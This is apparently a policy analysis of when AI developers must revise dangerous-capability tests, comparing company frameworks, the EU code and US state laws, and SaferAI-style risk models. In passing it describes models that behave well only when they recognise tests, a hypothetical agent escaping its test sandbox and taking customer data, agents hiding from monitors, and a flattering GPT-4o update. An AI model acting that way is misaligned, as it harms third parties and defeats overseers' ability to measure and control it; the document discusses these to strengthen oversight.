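Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months and whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so tripling both increases it ninefold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public change log that it once finished a round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing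 over thorough testing and better methods. A strict duty to run tests can therefore leave less time to revise them.

The 2023 policy also named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own. When staff replaced these with better ones, they arguably should have amended the policy too. Anthropic has since stopped specifying tests in the policy, partly because its most accurate tests change so often.

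In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. It had decided that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which set out test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The July 2026 version of the policy has no trigger for incidents, although Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

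OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its duties under the EU code and California law, and includes a check every six months and a response to incidents. OpenAI's only promise about revising the tests themselves is to reassess them "as needed".

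In April 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached Critical, its highest risk level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, when it already suspected that its Astra model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this suspicion and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for stronger safeguards. On 1 September the company rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework. A company cannot easily revise its policy before a model reaches a given risk level if the first warning comes from testing that model.

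Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on releases and jumps. The table compares the three companies' rules.

| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Risk Report every three to six months | Decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models | Reviews the framework yearly, with no fixed interval for testing models |
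| Jump in capability | Extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Tests small updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, and internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Decides whether to reassess a later version if it has gained materially and this could undermine the case for accepting its risks |
| New release or use | Extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model | Tests every frontier model before external release, and some major changes in how people can use a model | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with exceptions for low-risk ones |
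| Incident | No trigger in the policy | Updates its report if the incident materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | May update its risk assessment and safeguards |

### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Because a model could pass one round of tests and cross a critical level before the next, the company also sets a lower "alert threshold", leaving a safety buffer between the threshold and the critical level.

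The size of the buffer depends on how much a model can improve between tests. Suppose models become dangerous at effective compute X, and a developer tests each time effective compute has grown by a factor g. A model just below the alert threshold A can grow to gA before the next test, so A must be no higher than X/g for the alert to come in time.

Anthropic's first policy required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the alert at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the alert could reach two-thirds of the dangerous level before its next test, which left some room for error. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, so it needed an alert no higher than a sixth of the dangerous level. The same reasoning applies to tests scheduled by time. METR's time horizons quadruple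 in about six months at their recent pace, so if danger is measured on that scale, a test every six months would need its alert at a quarter of the dangerous level.

Developers have to guess from a test score how much more training would give a model a dangerous ability. Anthropic found that it couldn't predict this with confidence, and in one subject it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure and required informal estimates of future progress instead.

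Google DeepMind has kept the buffer but no longer specifies its size. It may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. It may also move the threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, as several biology tests did. But outsiders can't tell whether a change is justified or merely convenient unless the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, similarly criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

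### Noticing a jump in time

Companies know how much computing power they have used, so growth in it is fairly easy to notice, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Developers therefore have to look for jumps in capability itself, which they can find only by testing.

Google DeepMind checks for material changes after each round of post-training, using factors such as a model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks wouldn't show an improvement, and even a harder general benchmark may not show a gain in one narrow subject, such as virology. OpenAI's rule for small updates could also miss a gain, because a company that doesn't expect a significant one has little reason to look for it. Neither rule would have helped with the April 2025 update to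 GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering but not noticeably more capable.

The companies don't depend only on noticing jumps. Google DeepMind may run light versions of its danger tests alongside the general benchmarks, and its buffer is meant to absorb some delay. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release externally, whether or not it has noticed a jump. Anthropic's reports come out on a schedule. Internal models are probably the weakest point, because Anthropic's 30 days begin only when the company itself determines that the risk has increased.

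SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, makes a broader case for acting early. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly, before adequate safeguards exist.

Researchers graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their frameworks share the main weakness Yu and colleagues found in published benchmarks.

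These grades measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has written. They also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. But the criticism of vague wording still applies. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to show that a company has broken a promise.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* partly defends Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. The same argument applies to the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic didn't know how to measure. It would not be a good reason to have no rule for reviewing the tests after an incident, because any company could follow such a rule.

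### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to report serious incidents. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's broad duties into specific ones.

Under the code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities or use, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, possibly another company's.

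Another example comes close to a duty to revise tests. A developer may have to update its report if new developments undermine the "external validity" of its evaluations (how well the results carry over to real use), or if evaluation methods materially improve. This would presumably cover a saturated test, or evidence that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. OpenAI's summary of when it updates reports includes changes in capability, changes in use and serious incidents, but not near misses or outdated tests. OpenAI presents these only as examples, so it may still consider the other two.

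If the developer plans to change a model in a way that requires updating the report, it must finish the update before making the changed model available. Otherwise, it must finish within a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't materially changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

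Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, counted from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers don't have to report near misses to the AI Office.

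The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is enforcing the Act itself, so a developer that hasn't signed the code must show in some other way that it complies.

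### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define these incidents identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth, deceiving the developer, requires no harm, but the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside all four.

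They object that a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether catastrophe has become more likely, and that the purpose of reporting is to gather that information. They would extend reporting to unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. To reduce the burden, they suggest allowing more time for most reports and letting companies combine them.

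Even a reportable incident gives test writers little to use, because the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Such a report does not oblige the developer to change a test. California addresses revision indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, describe what would lead them to update it, and review it every year. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised to revise its tests after an incident therefore takes on a legal risk that a company promising only to "consider" revising them avoids.

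### One incident under all the rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer runs a cyber evaluation, with the usual filters off, on a model it already sells in Europe and the United States. The agent escapes the test environment and copies customer records from a company in France. Staff discover this on 3 March and resolve the incident on 20 April. Nobody is hurt, and the losses come to $200,000. The model hasn't changed since its release, so only rules triggered by incidents or fixed intervals can apply.

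| Rule | What the developer must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach | 8 March |
| EU code | Send a further report while the incident is unresolved | 5 April |
| EU code | Send a final report | 19 June |
| EU code | Update the Model Report if the incident undermines the case for accepting the risk | A reasonable time |
| RAISE Act | Report it, if it counts as a critical safety incident | 6 March |
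| SB 53 | Report it, if it counts as a critical safety incident | 18 March |
| Anthropic's policy | Include relevant evidence in the next Risk Report | Six months after the last report |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Investigate the cause and update the Model Report if necessary | No fixed date |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Nothing definite, though it may update its risk assessment and safeguards | No fixed date |

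The state deadlines probably don't apply, because nobody was injured and the losses are far below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Illinois uses the same definition, so the same should be true there. If the agent had also hidden its activity from the developer's monitors, the deception category might apply, but lawyers could still argue about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

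The developer could meet every fixed deadline in the table and still run the same test suite on its next model. Of these rules, the EU code gives it the strongest reason to change the suite, since an attack that no test predicted is good evidence that its evaluations don't carry over to real use. But the developer decides first whether its case still holds, and the Commission would have to challenge that decision. The new tests that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI wrote after the incidents of 2026 went further than any of these rules clearly require.

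Requiring a particular test by law would make that test harder to replace, a problem Anthropic had with its placeholder tasks. A lighter rule could require the developer to state whether its existing tests would have caught the failure and, if not, what it will change and by when. The EU's final report would be a sensible place for this statement, because by then the developer should know what went wrong.

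## Risk models for deciding when a test needs revising

Company frameworks and laws mostly leave developers to judge whether their tests still work. A risk model can inform that judgement. It quantifies each step towards a harm, so a developer can see how much the estimated harm would change if a particular test were misleading.

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It describes a method for building risk models, and a companion study applies the method to cyberattacks. The method is mainly meant to estimate harm, but the researchers also suggest using it to decide which tests need more work.

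### Six steps from a scenario to a total

The researchers first choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Existing classifications give about 560 combinations, far too many to study, so the researchers keep those that are realistic, common in past attacks or likely to change with AI's help.

The second step is to describe each scenario with four quantities, which multiply to give the expected loss per year:

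expected loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attacker has to get through several stages. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Splitting an attack into small stages makes it easier to match each stage with a test, but it can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

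Third, the researchers estimate a baseline, the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI. They take this from records of past attacks and ask a specialist to check it. In one trial of the process, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators. These are measurements, such as benchmark scores, that can stand in for quantities nobody can observe directly.

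In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift using about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that solves it and all easier ones at least nine times in ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write working malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and can then change them.

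Finally, a computer simulates the total. It draws a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times with different experts. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Once the experts have done this work, anyone can estimate the risk from a new model by looking up its benchmark score. This stops working when the benchmark is saturated, because the experts' estimates go no higher than a perfect score. A developer that relies on such a risk model therefore has to replace the benchmark before its models solve every task, and ask the experts for new estimates.

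### Why the indicators are benchmarks

Murray and colleagues considered three other indicators: attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour, trials that compare people with and without AI, and incident reports. They think the first two give fuller evidence than benchmarks, but both are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested, which may be obsolete within months.

The researchers did not use incident reports because too few involve AI to support a statistical estimate, even before allowing for bias in which harms get reported. The reports also describe the behaviour of existing models, which a new model may not share. Benchmarks are cheap, work on almost any model, and let experts consider a level of ability that no model has reached yet. The researchers would add incident data as more becomes available.

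Past incidents still affect the result through the baseline, which comes largely from records of real attacks. It is sensible to combine these records with a benchmark, since the records show how often criminals attack hospitals and what the attacks cost, and the benchmark measures what a new model can do. This approach is harder to apply to biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of data about breaches, but biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

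The baseline will also get harder to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that as more attackers use AI, researchers will find fewer attacks made without it to compare against. Common records of software vulnerabilities typically don't show whether AI was involved.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried out the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. They examined about two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

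The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, and then revise them. Because this was so much work, the researchers used people for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One real expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

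The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability, one based on the best benchmark scores available in October 2025 and the other on a model that could do every task. At the 2025 level, estimated losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and fraudulent email had the largest relative increase. No single quantity explained the increases across all the scenarios, so AI seemed to raise both the number and the quality of attacks.

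In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that current AI could mislead skilled attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause: the experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

An invented example shows how this can turn an increase in estimated damage into a fall. The study calculates the average of some quantities as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $20 million, which gives an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.1 million, with a range of only $0.5 million to $1.7 million, which gives an average of $1.1 million. The most likely damage has risen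 by 10%, but the average has fallen by nearly three-quarters because the expert left out the rare, very expensive attacks.

### Language models as stand-in experts

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the real experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the real experts', by up to 70%.

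These differences compound when the computer multiplies the quantities. If the simulated experts put the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage each at half the humans' figures, the total would be an eighth as large. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models also rated security risks lower than senior and specialist staff did. A developer that used only simulated experts might therefore conclude too readily that revising its tests could wait.

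The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a model that could do a harder task, which makes little sense if the model can do all the easier ones as well. Their answers varied less than the humans', possibly because the same model simulated all five experts.

The human estimates also had problems. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates were therefore least certain for the most capable models, whose risks developers most need to know.

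Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but think the results can help to rank risks.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested language models as experts more thoroughly, though it is not fully independent of the cyber study, which Fritz also co-wrote. The researchers hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

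That is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that they can predict what criminals will do with a model, where there are no known answers to check against. The simulated experts were also overconfident. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The main advantage of simulated experts is speed. A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. At METR's 89-day doubling time, AI agents' time horizons would double before the human experts had finished. It seems reasonable to use simulated experts for frequent updates and human experts to check the quantities that matter most.

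### Choosing which test to revise

A made-up attack shows how a risk model can help to rank tests. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $1 million = $80 million

The developer has a test for each step but doesn't fully trust any of them. Its best test, for the first step, puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The test for the second step is old and nearly saturated, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. Changing one step at a time gives these losses:

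| Uncertain step | Range of its probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 to 0.6 | $64 million to $96 million |
| Second | 0.02 to 0.5 | $8 million to $200 million |

The second step's test should come first, because better information about it could change the estimate far more. This is called a sensitivity analysis.

The calculation can also guide the design of the new test. Suppose the developer will not release a model if the expected loss is above $100 million. The first step alone can't push the loss over that limit, but the second does once its probability passes 0.25. The new test therefore needs to show whether the second step's probability is above or below about 0.25, and effort spent distinguishing 0.03 from 0.05 would be wasted.

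A wide range isn't always a reason to revise a test. The uncertainty about the second step might come from how well companies defend themselves, which no test of the model would reveal. The developer would then do better to collect data on defences.

Real cases may not give such a clear answer. Murray and colleagues found that the four main quantities contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in their nine scenarios. But their results do point to a missing test. The scenario with the largest increase was fraudulent email, which the simulated experts explained by AI's ability to research victims and write personal messages. Neither of the two benchmarks tests that ability directly, so the simulated experts had to guess how well a model could deceive an office worker from how well it solved hacking puzzles. The researchers list the lack of a suitable benchmark as a limitation, and a test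 of this ability looks like a good candidate for the next one to write.

### How much one incident should change an estimate

After an incident, a developer has to decide whether it was bad luck or a sign that the risk is higher than it thought. The answer depends on how much evidence was behind the earlier estimate. A standard way to do the calculation is to describe the uncertainty about a yearly rate with a gamma distribution. This treats the earlier evidence as if it were a incidents in b years, so the estimated rate is a/b. After n more incidents in t more years, the estimate becomes

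(a + n)/(b + t)

Suppose the estimated rate is 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years. If the estimate is based on the equivalent of ten years' evidence, a is 1 and b is 10. If it is based on the equivalent of 100 years' evidence, a is 10 and b is 100. Using 100 similar AI agents for one year might provide as much evidence as using one for 100 years.

| Weight of earlier evidence | Estimate before | After a year with one incident | After a year with none |
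|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.091 |
| 100 years | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.099 |

One incident nearly doubles the first estimate but barely changes the second. A year without incidents lowers both only slightly, and after one incident it would take nine such years to bring either estimate back to 0.1.

For AI, the smaller weight will usually be more realistic. Evidence about earlier models counts for less when new models have different abilities, so a developer should reduce the weight with each generation. An estimate from experts who have seen no incidents should probably have even less weight.

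The formula also assumes that the developer has already thought of this kind of incident and given it a rate. Before July 2026, a risk model of cyber evaluations might have had no entry for hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company. After an incident like that, someone has to add a new path to the risk model, and probably a new test, rather than just adjust the rate of a familiar incident.

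### When a revision is worth its cost

A simple rule for timing is to revise a test when the expected harm from one more release under the old test exceeds the cost of revising it. This rule is an illustration, not an established standard. Written as a formula, it is

q × m × H > C

Here q is the chance that the next model is dangerous in the way the test is meant to detect, and m is the chance that the old test misses this. H is the harm if the developer then releases the model, and C is the cost of the revision, including any delay.

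Suppose q is 5%, H is $80 million and C is $500,000. If the test misses 10% of dangerous models, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × $80 million, or $400,000. This is less than C, so the revision can wait. The expected harm equals C when the test misses 12.5% of dangerous models.

Now suppose a model passes the test, goes on sale, and turns out to be dangerous. The developer should then raise its estimate of the test's miss rate. If the 10% estimate was based on the equivalent of ten earlier cases, one more miss makes it 2 out of 11, or 18%. The expected harm from the next release rises to about $727,000, and the developer should revise the test. If the estimate was based on 100 cases, the miss rate rises only to 10.9% and the expected harm to about $436,000, which is still below the cost of revising the test.

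Under the same rule, a test can need revising before any incident. As models improve, q may rise because more of them have the dangerous ability, and m may rise because they get better at recognising the test. A developer that tracks both could start the revision early, but it would also need to allow for the time the work takes. For METR's task suite, that meant starting well before models reached the suite's ceiling.

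Strictly, the developer should count only the harm that the new test would prevent. If the new test would still miss 5% of dangerous models, the benefit in the example falls from $727,000 to about $527,000, just above the cost. A stricter test may also add to the cost by holding back harmless models.

Another difficulty is that the developer pays for the revision while other people suffer most of the harm. If the developer expects to compensate only a tenth of the damage, it will treat $727,000 of harm as about $73,000 and keep the old test. So the rule works best when the person applying it counts harm to everyone, which may be a reason to involve a regulator.

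Comparing expected harm with the cost of revising a test is least helpful for catastrophes. If an epidemic would do $1 trillion of harm, a one-in-a-million chance of causing it is an expected loss of $1 million, and a one-in-ten-million chance is $100,000. A $500,000 revision would be worthwhile at the first probability but not the second, and no one can measure probabilities that small. For harms like this, it is more sensible to revise the test whenever there is a good reason to doubt it.

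### Scoring how benchmarks fail

Developers rarely know how often their tests miss a dangerous model, but they can look for weaknesses in how a test was built. In October 2025, Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, and his colleagues published a method for doing this called BenchRisk. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, and 196 precautions against them.

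BenchRisk gives each way a benchmark can fail a severity between 0 and 1, chosen by the researchers, and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark gets points for the risk that its precautions remove. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can train a model to do well on it, which BenchRisk gives a severity of 0.8. Restricting such runs cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, leaving a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the benchmark gets 0.56 points. Two precautions that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. Multiplying the reductions is probably optimistic in some cases, because a single leak can defeat several precautions.

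The points add up to a score from 0 to 100 in each of five areas: whether the benchmark covers what it claims to, whether its results are correct, whether they are consistent, whether users can understand them, and how long the benchmark will stay useful. The last area, which BenchRisk calls longevity, matters most for deciding when to revise.

Most of the 26 benchmarks that BenchRisk scored did very badly on longevity. The median was 5.5 out of 100, and six scored zero. GPQA, the set of science questions on which models reached human level within a year, scored 5. Only two scored above 28. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test used in competitions, scored 52, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark meant to inform business decisions, scored 75. BenchRisk and AILuminate share some authors, so AILuminate's high score needs outside confirmation.

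Both high-scoring benchmarks keep important material secret. Most of the others came from academic researchers, who are expected to publish their data so that others can repeat the work. It is difficult to make a benchmark both easy to check and hard to train for. A developer could compromise by publishing a sample of the questions and keeping the rest private.

It is not yet clear whether the longevity score predicts how long a benchmark lasts. The researchers compared seven benchmarks and found that scores rose more slowly on the private ARC-AGI test than on the others, but they say seven is far too few to draw a conclusion. Reviewers also disagreed about the scores. Five reviewers who separately assessed one benchmark all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect).

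BenchRisk's likelihoods are judgements on a scale, not measured frequencies, so a developer can't use them directly as the miss rate in the timing rule. But they can help the developer decide which tests to examine first. A low longevity score is a reason to start planning a replacement as soon as the benchmark is published.

### Safety cases with live indicators

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim, such as "this model does not make serious cyberattacks much easier", into smaller claims that are each supported by evidence. Murray and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases in their research and policies.

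A risk model lays out events in the order they might happen and is meant to cover every important scenario, while a safety case gives reasons for a conclusion. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases, since a safety case doesn't by itself estimate how likely or how bad a harm would be.

An ordinary safety case describes the situation on the day somebody wrote it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from 2024, proposed connecting the argument to live indicators so that developers can keep it up to date. Imagine a safety case with these three claims:

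| Claim | Indicator | When to review the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out the second step of the attack | Score on the test for that step | The score passes 40% |
| The test still measures the model's full ability | Best score of any model on the same test | Any model passes 80% |
| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Difference between test results and monitored use | The difference doubles |

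The second row is the most useful for revising tests because it shows when a test is approaching saturation, even if the developer's own model still scores poorly on it. The limits here are invented, and a developer would need to justify its own.

Unlike the rules in company frameworks, this approach ties each piece of evidence to the conclusion it supports, so a developer that learns one test is faulty can see at once which claims are in doubt. The EU code has a similar purpose in requiring developers to update a Model Report when something undermines the report's reasoning, but they have to notice the problem first.

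Live indicators can cover only the assumptions that someone wrote down. A safety case for OpenAI's cyber evaluations might have tracked how many tasks its models could solve, which would have given no warning that agents were messaging one another. Indicators can also be falsely reassuring. If a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, its scores will stay within the limits.

Another problem with safety cases is that small doubts about individual claims add up. If a developer is 99% sure of each of ten independent claims, it can be only about 90% sure of a main claim that depends on all of them. That may be enough for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad advice, but not for a model that could help start an epidemic.

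More recent work makes it easier for outsiders to challenge the link between a test and a risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public website that rates models on risks named in the EU code. It is not a safety case, but users can trace each rating to the benchmarks behind it and see whether it changes when they use the worst score instead of the average. The code and data are public, so anyone who thinks a benchmark is a poor guide to a risk can change the link between them and recalculate the ratings.

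### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics can object that putting numbers on such uncertain risks makes guesses look like measurements. Nine experts, chosen because they were available, estimated how criminals would use AI systems that did not exist yet. A computer then turned their answers into dollar amounts. Someone who sees only "$80 million" may treat the figure as a fact.

The calculations can also contain hidden assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models treat their quantities as independent, usually without justification. With ten quantities, there are 45 pairs that might be related. SaferAI partly addresses this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has. But it doesn't allow for a link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

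That link can change the expected loss. In the three-step example, 8% of 1,000 attempts succeed. Suppose the true success rate is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, and the number of attempts is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500. If the two are unrelated, the expected loss is still $80 million. But if the higher success rate always comes with the higher number of attempts, the expected loss is $100 million, the average of $20 million and $180 million. The developer's limit was $100 million, so its decision to release the model could depend on an assumption that isn't shown in the result.

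SaferAI replies that people can check and correct a number. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage from cyberattacks fits almost any outcome, but if experts predict a tenfold increase and the damage hardly changes, somebody has to find out which estimate was wrong. With a separate number for each step, readers can also see which steps two experts disagree on.

This has already worked in practice. The forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices turned out far too high, and because they were numbers, everyone could see by how much. Lorenz and Fritz found a smaller error when they repeated the ransomware study with language models. The simulated panels' estimates for one question differed consistently from the human experts'. By reading the written reasons, the researchers found that the question was ambiguous. They reworded it, ran the panels again, and got consistent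 answers.

The second example shows that two groups can be brought to agree, but Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They would like to publish predictions before trials that compare attackers with and without AI, then check those predictions against the results. One of their risk models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. They say security companies could check this prediction against their own data.

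Even that check would be difficult. Attackers, defenders and AI models all change at the same time, so a rise in attacks might not be caused by the latest model. Sources also disagree widely about how much damage attacks do.

The reply therefore holds only where someone checks the figures. SaferAI's figures for cyberattacks could improve over several years, but a figure for the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic may never be properly tested. Central estimates should always appear with their ranges, though the ranges can also be too narrow. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

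The objection is also stronger against some uses than others. Suppose every loss in the three-step example is five times too high because the developer overestimated the damage from each attack. The corrected range is $1.6 million to $40 million for the second step and about $13 million to $19 million for the first. The second step's test is still the one to revise first. But the developer's decision about release could change, because both ranges are now well below the $100 million limit.
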